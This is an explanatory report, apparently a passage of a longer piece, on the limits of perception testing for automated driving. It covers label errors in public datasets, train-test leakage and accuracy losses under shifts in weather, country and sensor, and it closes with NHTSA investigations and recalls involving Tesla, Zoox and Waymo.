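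Diviš and colleagues attribute the gap to low camera resolution, recording conditions and labelling rules that exclude objects below a certain size in the image. They also note that Waymo restricted its lidars to 75 metres. Scoring rules can exclude still more objects. The nuScenes tracking challenge only scores objects within 40 to 50 metres, but a car needs 55 metres to stop from 100 kilometres an hour, so the challenge cannot test whether a model would detect an obstacle in time at country-road speeds.

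### What a label costs

The costs start with recording, which requires drivers, vehicles and storage for very large files. Someone then selects frames and writes the labelling rules, which define what counts as an object, how much of a half-hidden cyclist goes inside the box, and which parts of the image annotators may skip. These rules can't cover every case. Hoss points out that the nuScenes instructions are clear and detailed, but still tell annotators to label when "reasonably sure" of an object's shape and position and to use their "best judgment" on the box.

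Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured how long drawing and review took when annotators relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. Drawing a box directly took 44 seconds on average. Marking each person with a point first, then having three annotators draw a box around it, took 93 seconds.

Eleven people reviewed each box by answering "Is the object a pedestrian?", which took 38 seconds per box in total. In a more careful version, reviewers answered separate questions about whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and extra answers were collected where they disagreed. This took 78 seconds per box. The final labels combined both ways of drawing boxes with the careful review and took 229 seconds per box, excluding the manual removal of duplicates.

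At about 3.8 minutes per pedestrian, labelling 3,000 pedestrians once each takes 190 hours. A frame with 20 pedestrians takes 76 minutes, near the top of the range of 5 to 90 minutes per frame that Gottschalk and colleagues used for their trillion-euro estimate. The fastest combination, at 82 seconds per box, would cut the time by almost two-thirds. But the single-question review introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling added more errors than it removed.

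Developers have to revisit their labels when the labelling rules change. If a developer adds a class for electric scooters, someone has to recheck every frame that shows a pedestrian, since some of those pedestrians may be scooter riders. A new camera creates more work, because the old recordings no longer show what the car will see, and the developer has to record and label new drives. Automatic labelling can do much of the drawing, but people then have to check its labels.

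### Missing and misplaced boxes

The error rate that Penquitt and colleagues reported in their 2025 audit of KITTI's pedestrian labels depends strongly on which people are counted. It was 18 per cent under a strict count and 49 per cent when every visible person counted. The strict count left out people less than 25 pixels tall, cases on which reviewers disagreed, and regions that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care" because they contain unlabelled objects. On that count, 97 pedestrians were missing and 109 had a badly placed box, compared with 896 pedestrians in the original labels for the same images. The broader count gave 683 missing and 179 misplaced.

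The misplaced boxes distort a test in the opposite direction from the missing ones. A box counts as misplaced if its intersection over union with the corrected box is below 0.5, the usual threshold for a match. A detector that drew the correct box around all 109 people would therefore score 109 misses (12 per cent of the labelled pedestrians) and 109 false alarms.

The larger audit of 2026 covered all objects in KITTI and Cityscapes, along with two collections of everyday photographs. Over three rounds, Penquitt and colleagues asked annotators to mark every object they could see, and had at least eleven people classify each one. The percentages below are relative to the number of original labels.

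| Type of error | KITTI, all objects | KITTI, large and clear objects | Cityscapes, all objects | Cityscapes, large and clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Misplaced box | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

"Large and clear" means at least 40 pixels tall, with at least 80 per cent agreement on the class. The 57.4 per cent for KITTI includes objects in regions that the makers deliberately left unlabelled, so it is not a fair measure of carelessness. It is a better guide to how much a test on KITTI leaves out, since a model is not penalised for missing a person in a "don't care" region. Experts who checked a sample of 600 KITTI images found that the relabelled data still lacked labels for 11.6 per cent of the visible objects.

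Relabelling changed the detectors' scores considerably. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI, scored 78.5 points of average precision against the original labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which takes object names as text and was not trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues say that model rankings stay largely stable across their four datasets, but this is hard to accept for KITTI, where Grounding DINO went from fourth place to first. They suggest that the trained detectors had adapted to the original data. A detector trained on KITTI's labels learns to ignore the kinds of objects that KITTI's annotators ignored, and it scores higher when the test labels omit them too.

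For nuScenes the evidence is more indirect. In *LMD*, Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues (2023) examined cases where a lidar detector reported an object that had no matching label in the dataset. They trained a second model to judge which of these apparent false alarms were probably real objects, then checked the 100 most likely candidates by hand. The label was wrong or missing in 43 of them, compared with 3 of 100 apparent false alarms drawn at random. These are shares of the detector's false alarms, so they do not give an error rate for the whole dataset, but they do mean that the detector was somewhat more precise than its score suggested.

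*An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025) gives a higher figure for the nuScenes labels that assign a class to every lidar point. Citing earlier work, it reports that at least 5.69 per cent of the points in the validation data are mislabelled. I would not put much weight on this figure, because the paper's table links it to a range of coordinates (50 metres to each side and a band of heights), which looks more like a blanket rule for distant points than the result of checking each point.

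Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed account of a company's own labels in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*. Their tool, Fixy, learns from existing labels how large and how fast each class of object usually is. It then finds objects that a lidar model followed over several frames but no annotator labelled, and scores each by how plausible it is, so that an auditor can start with the highest scores. In one example, the model detects a truck twice, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If these values have likelihoods of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the truck's score is the average of their logarithms, −1.17.

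Kang and colleagues found missing objects in 32 of the 46 Lyft Level 5 scenes they searched, including moving cars within 20 metres of the vehicle. They also exhaustively checked one 15-second scene from the Toyota Research Institute's internal dataset, in which professional annotators had missed 24 objects. The top-ranked suggestions from the tool Fixy included 18 of them. One scene is too little to establish how well the tool works in general, although Kang and colleagues believe the result is typical.

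### A claim of 0.1 per cent when 2 per cent of labels are missing

Suppose a test set shows 100,000 real pedestrians and annotators labelled 98,000 of them. A model misses 98 of the labelled ones, so its measured miss rate is 0.1 per cent. The tester doesn't count misses among the 2,000 unlabelled pedestrians and counts any detection of them as a false alarm. The model may therefore have missed anywhere from 98 to 2,098 pedestrians, which puts its true miss rate between 0.098 and 2.1 per cent.

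If u is the share of pedestrians without a label, m the measured miss rate and q the miss rate among the unlabelled, then

true miss rate = (1 − u) × m + u × q.

The claimed miss rate of 0.1 per cent holds only if the model misses no more than 2 of the 2,000 unlabelled people. That is unlikely, because the people annotators overlook tend to be small, dark or half hidden. If the model misses one in five of them, its true miss rate is 0.5 per cent, five times the claimed rate.

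Reviewing the false alarms recovers the unlabelled people whom the model found, but not those whom both the model and the annotators missed. Tools that use other detectors to search for label errors have a similar limit. In the 2025 audit, one detector's output contained 186 of the 330 known errors in the pedestrian labels, and another's contained 260. Results also differ on how best to rank suspected errors. On nuScenes, Riedlinger and colleagues' second model did far better than the detector's own confidence, which found only 6 errors in its top 100. In the 2026 audit, ranking by confidence beat every more elaborate method on camera images, but at its best setting found only 62 per cent of the errors in KITTI and 44 per cent of those in Cityscapes.

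A second annotator, like a second network, is of limited help because the two tend to make the same mistakes. If two people each overlook 2 per cent of pedestrians and their oversights have a correlation of 0.5, both overlook the same person in about 1 per cent of cases. Penquitt and colleagues used two search procedures with three annotators each and estimated, from a sample of 200 images, that they had still missed about 0.5 per cent of the pedestrians, which is too many to verify a miss rate of 0.1 per cent.

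### Training and test frames from the same drive

A model may also score well because its training data contained nearly the same frames as the test. Uřičář and colleagues report that companies often pool all their images and then split them at random, or at best so that each part has the same mix of classes. If a developer randomly splits consecutive video frames and puts 80 per cent into training, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the two frames next to any test frame is in the training data. The test then partly measures how well the model has memorised a particular street.

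Keeping each drive entirely in either the training or the test data avoids this overlap. Riedlinger and colleagues divided both KITTI and nuScenes by scene, but Penquitt and colleagues split KITTI image by image when they trained the detectors for their 2025 audit. Separate drives can still pass the same buildings and parked cars, so a stricter test would keep whole districts or cities out of the training data. Uřičář and colleagues do not measure how much such overlap raises a score.

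They describe two further habits that weaken a test set over time. Engineers look through the test data for cases the model gets wrong and move those frames into training, although collecting similar new examples would be better. Teams also try many versions of a model on the same test and report the best. If a team tries 20 models that each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

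### Which pedestrians the labels describe

KITTI's classes distinguish pedestrians, cyclists and people who are sitting, but they do not record age, skin tone or wheelchair use. To calculate a miss rate for children, someone would first have to go back to the images.

An audit's definitions can exclude a group of people. In the 2025 relabelling of KITTI, the probability that a box contains a pedestrian is the probability that it shows a real human multiplied by the probability that the person is walking, running or standing. Someone in a wheelchair would probably score low on the second factor, so the audit would not count it as an error if the original annotators had missed that person.

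The groups are also small. KITTI has 4,487 labelled pedestrians. If one in twenty were a child, there would be 224 children, and detecting all of them would show that a model's miss rate for children was below 1.3 per cent. Comparing groups takes more data. If a model misses 4 per cent of children and 2 per cent of adults, a tester needs about 1,140 independent examples of each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses children more often.

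Any difference a tester finds between groups of people is open to dispute. Annotators judge skin tone or age from a small and often dark patch of an image, and if they drop the unclear cases, they remove many of the people the model is most likely to miss. One group may also appear more often at night or farther from the car. Comparing people at the same distance and in the same light controls for this, but it leaves fewer people in groups that are already small.

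Ordinary recording cannot supply the missing data for some situations involving children. Uřičář and colleagues give the example of a toddler sitting behind a car that is about to reverse, which would be illegal to stage in most countries.

### Private test sets

Audits of KITTI and nuScenes cannot show whether a manufacturer's test set is better or worse than those datasets. Uřičář and colleagues say that licences prevent companies from using public datasets freely in production, so outsiders have not examined most of the data behind a commercial release. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had gathered more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, but mileage does not show how many frames are labelled or how many of those labels are correct.

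The little evidence from inside companies is mixed. Kang and colleagues attribute their internal model's better performance to training data that experts had already audited, and they call the public Lyft data very noisy. But their experts could not check everything. An internal audit missed a motorcycle that passed close to the test vehicle and was visible for less than a second, and the researchers found it only when they ran Fixy. Riedlinger and colleagues tested their method of judging detections on a private dataset from the supplier Aptiv, which has about 285,000 labelled boxes from city streets, country roads and motorways. However, they published counts of label errors only for KITTI and nuScenes.

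## Controlled experiments: accuracy before and after a known change of conditions

Outsiders can't check a manufacturer's private test set, but they can use public datasets to measure how much a given change of conditions reduces a model's accuracy. Researchers usually train a model on one dataset and then, without altering it, test it on labelled data that differ in a known respect, such as country, weather or camera.

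### Harder data and unfamiliar data

A model may score lower on the new data because the conditions are unfamiliar to it, or because they are difficult for any model. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets, includes an example from farming. A model trained to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields scores lower on North American fields. But wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are harder to tell apart, so a model trained in North America might do badly there too.

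To separate the two explanations, researchers need a second model that has trained on the target data. If S is the source data, T is the target data, and S→T means "trained on S, tested on T", the total drop splits into two parts:

score(S→S) − score(S→T) = [score(S→S) − score(T→T)] + [score(T→T) − score(S→T)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the loss caused by the shift. A developer deciding whether to collect training data in a new city needs the second figure, because training data doesn't change how difficult the city is. To estimate safety, the developer needs the sum of both, because a missed pedestrian is in equal danger whether difficulty or the shift caused the miss.

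The second model should have about as much training data as the first, but there are usually too few target data to train it on those alone. Koh and colleagues therefore often replace part of the source training data with target data and test on the remaining target data. On wheat, a model trained on this mixture scored 63.3 per cent and one trained only on the source regions scored 49.6, so the shift lowered accuracy by 13.7 points.

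### Lidar detectors that learned the size of German cars

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the lidar detector PointRCNN separately on each of five datasets and tested each version on all five. KITTI was recorded around Karlsruhe, and the other four come mostly from American cities. The table gives the average precision for cars within 70 metres, including partly hidden ones. The KITTI-trained detector scored 66.7 on KITTI. The two columns that split the drop come from applying the formula above to the published scores.

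| Test data | KITTI-trained detector | Detector trained on the test dataset | Drop from harder data | Drop from shift | KITTI-trained detector after correction for car size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 22.2 | 42.8 | 23.9 | 20.6 | 37.1 |
| nuScenes | 8.8 | 20.5 | 46.2 | 11.7 | 15.8 |
| Lyft Level 5 | 34.2 | 65.5 | 1.2 | 31.3 | 53.5 |
| Waymo Open | 12.6 | 67.7 | −1.0 | 55.1 | 49.4 |

The KITTI-trained detector lost more than 50 points on both Waymo and nuScenes. Waymo's data are no harder than KITTI's, so the whole loss there comes from the shift, but four-fifths of the loss on nuScenes comes from harder data. The nuScenes lidar has only 32 beams and records about a tenth as many laser points per car as Waymo's.

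A before-and-after comparison can hide a shift. The detector trained on nuScenes scored 20.5 on nuScenes and 29.0 on Waymo, which looks like an improvement, but the detector trained on Waymo scored 38.7 points higher than it on Waymo data.

KITTI had only 3,712 training frames, while each of the other datasets had 11,000 to 13,000, so the small training set may explain part of the loss in the "shift" column. It can't be the main cause, because the loss was just as large in the other direction. The Waymo-trained detector scored 12.6 on KITTI, while the KITTI-trained detector scored 66.7 there with less than a third of the training data.

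Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause. They had counted a car as detected only if the predicted and labelled boxes had a three-dimensional intersection over union above 0.7. On KITTI test data, when they lowered this threshold below 0.4, the detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, which showed that those detectors had found the cars but predicted their boxes inaccurately.

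The detector's boxes were mostly the wrong size. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about 5 metres long, while in Germany it was the 4-metre Volkswagen Golf. A lidar measures only the near sides of a car, so the detector estimates how far back the car extends from the cars in its training data. Even a small size error can push a box below the overlap threshold. A box in exactly the right place but 13 per cent too large in length, width and height has an overlap of 0.69 and counts as a miss. Seen from above, where height doesn't matter, the same box has an overlap of 0.78 and counts as a hit.

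Setting each detected box to the car's true size, without changing its position or direction, raised the KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo from 12.6 to 59.1. This gain slightly overstates the role of size, since true sizes would probably help the Waymo-trained detector too.

The practical correction requires only the average length, width and height of cars in the target region, which a developer could get from registration or sales records. Wang and colleagues added the difference between the two regions' averages to the dimensions of every labelled car in the source data. They stretched or shrank the laser points inside each box to match, then trained the detector further on the altered frames. This recovered 60 to 72 per cent of the shift loss when they moved from KITTI to the other datasets, and 26 to 76 per cent in the opposite direction. Adding the difference directly to the detector's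 output often lowered accuracy, because the detector had already partly adjusted its boxes to the new cars.

The experiment scored only cars, so it gives no miss rate for pedestrians in a new country. It may also overstate the danger of the lost accuracy, because a car that locates the rear of a pickup truck accurately can brake in time even if it underestimates the truck's length by a metre. *Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen* (2024) argues that the usual overlap scores are a poor guide across datasets for this reason, and proposes judging detectors on the surfaces nearest to the vehicle. *CornerPoint3D* (2025) similarly uses the object's nearest corner instead of its centre.

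Newer network designs did not solve the problem. *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) tested convolutional and transformer detectors, including TransFusion, which combines lidar with camera images, on KITTI, Waymo and nuScenes. All of them failed in similar ways when trained on one dataset and tested on another.

Moving from KITTI to Waymo changes the country, the cars, the lidar and the labelling team at once. Wang and colleagues made a good case that the cars mainly explain the drop in accuracy, partly by checking that most labelled boxes fitted tightly around the laser points. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out a further difficulty for ordinary camera detectors, which is that datasets differ in their lists of classes as well as their images, and a single score mixes the two effects.

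*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the sensor setup by using the driving simulator CARLA to reproduce the difference in camera positions between a very small car and a sport utility vehicle. Detectors lost significant accuracy when moved from one vehicle to the other, though some architectures coped better than others. Re-rendering the existing recordings to match the new cameras' views recovered much of the lost accuracy. A manufacturer that fits the same perception model to several vehicles therefore can't assume that test results from one apply to the others.

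### Fog, night, rain and snow

The most careful set of real images for testing changes in weather and light is the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (*ACDC*; Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), recorded in Switzerland. It has about 1,000 images each of fog, night, rain and snow. The researchers drove every route again in clear daylight and used GPS to pair each image with one taken from nearly the same place. Annotators first labelled what they could identify in the adverse-condition image, then used the clear one to fill in regions they could not make out. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average.

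The task is to assign one of 19 classes to every pixel, scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The segmentation network HRNet scored 80.4 per cent when trained and tested on Cityscapes, a dataset of clear daytime images. The table gives its scores on ACDC.

| Condition | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC | Loss from shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38.4% | 74.7% | 36.3 points |
| Night | 20.6% | 65.3% | 44.7 points |
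| Rain | 44.8% | 77.7% | 32.9 points |
| Snow | 35.1% | 76.3% | 41.2 points |
| All four | 35.3% | 75.0% | 39.7 points |

Harder images account for only 5.4 points of the total 45.1-point drop. At night, however, even the ACDC-trained network scored 15 points below the Cityscapes result. A network trained on both datasets scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so HRNet could learn to handle bad conditions without getting worse in good ones.

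Weather and darkness account for only part of the 39.7 points, because Cityscapes and ACDC also differ in country and camera. Even within ACDC, the camera was in front of the windscreen at night but behind it in fog, rain and snow. Sakaridis and colleagues also trained another network, DeepLabv3+, on one condition at a time and tested it on the others, which gives an idea of how much these differences matter. On night images, the network scored 25.0 when trained on Cityscapes, 46.0 when trained only on ACDC's daytime rain images, and 59.2 when trained on ACDC's night images.

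Adapting to the rain images therefore closed about 60 per cent of the gap without using any night images. The network may have learned something useful about reflections from the wet roads, but it had probably also adapted to the Swiss streets and the camera. Comparing the same model's scores on each foggy image and its clear counterpart would isolate the effect of weather better.

Clear-weather scores were a poor guide to which network would do best in adverse conditions. HRNet was the best of the four networks trained on ACDC, but when trained on Cityscapes it scored lower than the older RefineNet (35.3 against 43.7). Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that networks like HRNet have enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes. A developer who picks the model with the highest clear-weather score may therefore pick the one that loses the most accuracy in snow.

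The averages also hide differences between classes. When DeepLabv3+ was trained separately on each condition, its overall score was lowest at night, but its score for people was lowest in fog, at 53.5, compared with 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute this to low contrast combined with the few pixels that a distant person covers. Roads and pavements had their lowest scores in snow, which makes them look alike.

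They also compared eight methods that adapt a model to new conditions using unlabelled images. With the older network DeepLabv2, which scored 38.0 without adaptation, six of the eight lowered the score. The best reached 45.7, less than the 47.1 from training on 100 labelled ACDC images. Labelling those images took about 330 hours. Training on them improved the scores for roads, pavements and sky a lot, but the score for people went from 43.1 to 42.5 and the score for riders fell from 22.1 to 16.5.

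### Noise, blur and painted snow

Images of real bad weather are slow to collect and label, so many researchers damage existing images instead. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied 15 kinds of damage to the images of three datasets, each at five levels of severity. The kinds are grouped into noise, blur, digital artefacts and artificial weather. Because the objects and labels are the same before and after, any change in a model's score must come from the damage.

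Faster R-CNN, a widely used camera detector, scored 36.4 points of average precision on clean Cityscapes images and 12.2 on the damaged ones, so it kept a third of its clean score. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it kept half. Michaelis and colleagues think the difference arises because Cityscapes contains many small objects.

Larger networks lost about as many points as smaller ones but kept a higher share of their score. On COCO, the basic version of Faster R-CNN fell from 36.3 to 18.2, and the strongest detector tested, Hybrid Task Cascade, fell from 50.6 to 32.7. Both lost about 18 points, but Hybrid Task Cascade kept 65 per cent of its score, compared with 50 per cent for Faster R-CNN, because it started higher.

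The amount of visible change in an image was a poor predictor of how much detection accuracy fell. Artificial fog alters nearly every pixel but leaves the outlines of objects in place, while one type of noise changes only a few pixels and ruins the detections. Michaelis and colleagues suspected that detectors rely too much on fine texture. To test this, they added copies of the training images, repainted in the textures of random paintings, to the training set. The score on damaged Cityscapes images rose from 12.2 to 17.2, with almost no loss on clean ones.

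They also tested with artificial fog designed to look realistic, at three densities with visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. The ordinary detector's score fell from 36.4 to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 respectively. In the thickest fog, training with the repainted images raised the score to 26.2. At least 7.5 of the 17.7 points lost there were therefore not due to information missing from the image, since a detector trained without fog recovered them.

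Real weather in the BDD100K driving videos caused smaller drops in accuracy. A detector trained on images tagged "clear" scored 27.8 on clear images, 27.6 on rainy ones and 23.6 on snowy ones. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 on daytime images and 21.5 on night images. Measuring how much of that 8.5-point drop comes from the shift would require a detector trained on night images for comparison.

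Michaelis and colleagues say that many of their "rainy" images show only a wet road, while Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of their recordings with intense rain, snow or fog. Some of the difference in results also comes from the tasks, since the models drew boxes in one study and labelled pixels in the other. Even so, a result for "performance in rain" is hard to interpret unless the tester reports how hard it was raining.

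There is only weak evidence here that robustness to artificial image damage predicts real-world robustness. Michaelis and colleagues report that training with repainted images improved accuracy in every real condition, but the gains were only 0.4 points in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night, compared with 5.0 points on damaged Cityscapes images. Koh and colleagues cite other research in which models that were robust to image damage still lost accuracy on a different dataset. Damage tests are more useful for finding a model's weaknesses than for predicting its accuracy when real conditions change.

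Later benchmarks extend the method to lidar and three-dimensional detection. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses versions of KITTI and nuScenes with 27 kinds of camera and lidar corruption and averages the results over five severities. This average gives a rare sensor fault as much weight as common drizzle, so a model can rank higher by improving on corruptions its cameras will almost never encounter. The KITTI version also tests only car detection.

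### How much newer models have recovered

In 2021, a segmentation network tested in ACDC's conditions without labels from them lost over half its score. *LiDSeg* (2026) trains a compact network on artificial pairs of clear and degraded images, then fine-tunes it with ACDC's labels. The network scores 75.07 per cent, about the same as HRNet five years earlier, and the paper describes this as comparable with larger models that adapt using unlabelled ACDC images. Those adaptation methods now get close to what labels achieve, so a developer who has unlabelled images of the new conditions can avoid most of the loss from shift on this dataset. Night is still the hardest condition.

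Large-scale pretraining does not remove the need for such images. Grounding DINO, a text-driven detector, rose to first place when annotators corrected KITTI's labels. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) tested it without further training on the artificially foggy version of Cityscapes, where it scored 34.3 per cent mean average precision. A method that combined Grounding DINO with a detector trained for the street scenes and adapted the result to the fog scored 52.9 per cent.

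The 18.6-point gap between them does not isolate the effect of fog. Grounding DINO had to infer what Cityscapes means by "rider" or "person", and any mismatch in definitions would lower its score in clear weather too.

*VOLA* (2026) tests changes in appearance separately from changes in the objects themselves. Its models label every part of a scene by how drivable and how vulnerable it is. After training in simulated towns, ordinary vision networks did well on real Cityscapes images, probably because they had already learned from millions of everyday photographs. But they did badly on kinds of object missing from their training. Mask2Former, the strongest on familiar scenes, recalled only 20 to 25 per cent of these objects. A model that also uses a vision-language network, trained on images paired with text, did clearly better on them.

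These results suggest that improvements in accuracy on familiar objects in unusual lighting may not carry over to unfamiliar objects, even when the lighting is familiar. A developer who sees only the Cityscapes score would conclude that the model transfers well.

Several recent tests use stronger designs than the old comparison of two unrelated datasets. *DriveFlow* (2025) removed every rainy scene from the nuScenes training data, then tested detectors on rainy and night scenes. The cameras and labelling rules stay the same, so rain is the main change. Its training method improved accuracy in both conditions. *MonoCT* (2025) adapts single-camera detectors from nuScenes and Lyft to KITTI and compares them with a detector trained directly on KITTI. *CityGen* (2026) provides a test with separate cities for training and evaluation, and reports that generating images in the style of the new city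 improves perception, segmentation and planning without labels from that city.

Results for end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path, are harder to interpret. *RoCA* (2025) moved such models between cities and found that, without any adaptation, its own training method held up better than the baseline. But it scored the models on collision rate and the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove, both of which measure planning. A model can miss a pedestrian on the far pavement and still plan the right path, so a good score in a new city doesn't establish a low miss rate there.

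### Shifts that did little harm

The experiments so far may overstate how often a change of conditions badly reduces a model's accuracy, because a benchmark with no drop leaves nothing for a new method to fix and is less likely to be published. Koh and colleagues state that they chose their ten datasets for their large drops, so the drop in all ten is not evidence about shifts in general.

They also describe datasets that they examined and left out, including Amazon reviews, where a model trained on reviews up to 2013 lost at most 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on reviews from later years. The only rejected dataset with driving data is a version of BDD100K in which the model must identify which of nine kinds of object, such as pedestrians, buses and traffic lights, appear anywhere in the image.

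The model was 87.1 per cent accurate on a mixture of day and night images and 89.7 per cent accurate on images taken outside daytime, so it did slightly better on the test expected to be harder. When Koh and colleagues trained it on images from New York and tested it on images from California, accuracy fell only from 87.9 to 86.9 per cent.

They attribute this to the task. At night, a model can detect that a car is present from its tail lights alone, but drawing an accurate box around the car is much harder. A poor model can also score high accuracy when most types of object are absent from most images. If buses appear in 5 per cent of images, a model that never detects a bus is right 95 per cent of the time.

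Another possible explanation is the training data. About half the images in the day-and-night experiment were taken outside daytime, so the model had already been trained on dark scenes. In the experiment by Michaelis and colleagues, a detector trained only on daytime images lost 28 per cent of its score at night on the same collection of videos. BDD100K also comes from tens of thousands of drivers, and a model trained on such varied footage may depend less on the features of one place than a detector trained on footage from a single car in Karlsruhe.

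The small drop suggests that a model trained on a large, varied dataset can move from New York to California with little loss of accuracy on a simple recognition task. It doesn't show whether the same model would detect a particular pedestrian at the kerb. Koh and colleagues recommend detection and segmentation as better tests for driving, and note that other researchers found lower scores at night on both.

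### Using a measured drop to estimate the miss rate

To use these experiments for a release decision, a developer first has to repeat them and measure the miss rate, which can't be calculated from average precision or mIoU alone. The same test frames can be used to measure the miss rate for pedestrians at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use, provided there are enough pedestrians in each condition. ACDC's validation set has only 106 night images, and *Beyond Boundaries* notes that none of them shows a bus, so they can't be used to measure a night-time miss rate for buses.

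The developer also has to weight each drop in accuracy by how often the condition occurs. ACDC can't be used to estimate this because it divides its images equally among fog, night, rain and snow. If a model misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in clear air and 12 per cent in dense fog, the fog adds 0.01 percentage points to the overall miss rate when 1 in 1,000 pedestrians is encountered in it, and 0.2 points when 1 in 50 is.

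The lack of tests under combined conditions is a bigger gap. Sakaridis and colleagues allowed only one adverse condition per recording, which makes the causes easier to separate but excludes rainy nights. Adding the accuracy lost at night to the accuracy lost in rain does not reliably predict the loss on a rainy night. The combined loss could be larger than the sum, because headlamps reflected in the road are a problem only when it is both dark and wet. It could also be smaller, if the same distant pedestrians are missed in either condition. Testing all combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. The 15 kinds of artificial damage form 105 pairs, and testing each pair with five severities for each kind of damage would require 2,625 versions of the dataset.

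Controlled experiments also cover only the conditions that someone thought to test. ACDC includes neither low sun nor smoke, although both have contributed to failures on public roads. A detector could score perfectly in all four of ACDC's conditions and still miss a motorcyclist with the setting sun behind him.

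## Reports from the road: investigations and recalls of deployed systems

Low sun and smoke, both missing from ACDC, have each led to official action over driving systems already in use on American roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, starts with a preliminary evaluation of a suspected defect. It may upgrade this to an engineering analysis, which is often the last step before a recall. In a software recall, the company files a public report on the defect and usually updates the cars remotely.

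Investigators start with a vehicle that did something wrong, and perception is only one of the parts that could have caused it. The table lists the part that failed in each case, as far as the official records show.

| Company and condition | Official record | Vehicles | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: glare, fog, dust | Investigation PE24031 (October 2024), upgraded to EA26002 (March 2026) | 3.2 million | Perception, and the software that should notice when the cameras can't see |
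| Zoox: heavy smoke | Recall 26E044 (July 2026) | 105 | Perception, possibly planning too |
| Waymo: stopped school buses | Recall 25E084 (December 2025), recall query RQ26006 (November 2026) | 3,067, then 2,895 | Prediction and planning at first, unclear since |
| Waymo: flooded roads | Recall 26E026 (May 2026) | 3,791 | Planning, after the car had detected the water |
| Waymo: closed freeway lanes | Recalls 26E035 (June 2026) and 26E086 (November 2026) | 3,871, then 4,488 | Perception, planning or both |

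### Tesla: cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver has to supervise it. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added a runtime monitor, software that checks during the drive whether perception is reliable. If glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras, the monitor should warn the driver in time to take over.

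NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD began with four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, the agency had identified nine, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person killed was a pedestrian and that the upgraded investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

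Both the monitor and the detector failed. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect that the cameras' view was degraded or warned the driver only just before the crash. In further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitor is supposed to catch the detector's failures, much as a second network would, but here both depend on the same cameras, so the same glare can cause both to fail.

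The nine crashes don't show how often FSD misses a vehicle in glare. A miss made the list only if something was in the car's path, the driver reacted too late, and someone reported the crash.

Tesla began work on an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Replaying old failures like this is worthwhile, but it can't reveal failures that the new version introduces, because all nine cases come from situations where the old version did badly. Nine cases are also too few to estimate precisely the share of crashes that the update affects. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 7 to 70 per cent.

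Tesla told NHTSA that "internal data and labeling limitations" prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. These labels appear to be tags on events in the fleet's records, not the boxes that annotators draw around pedestrians. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), which follows a Reuters report, mentions six further incidents under review.

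In a post that NHTSA later quoted to the company, Tesla said that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day. It presented this as the reason FSD can react safely to any scenario, "no matter how rare". One day at that rate is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to support a claim about death rates. But the mileage includes driving without FSD, and Tesla can't establish a failure rate from any number of miles if it can't reliably find the failures.

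The post appears in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July in which the agency asks Tesla for much of the data a perception test should produce. For two versions of the monitor, NHTSA wants the sizes of the training, validation and test sets and the number of examples showing fog, glare or airborne dust. It also wants to know how often the monitor warned correctly, warned falsely, missed a case or correctly gave no warning. A tester can count this last group, unlike true negatives in object detection, because the monitor gives a yes-or-no answer. For perception itself, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

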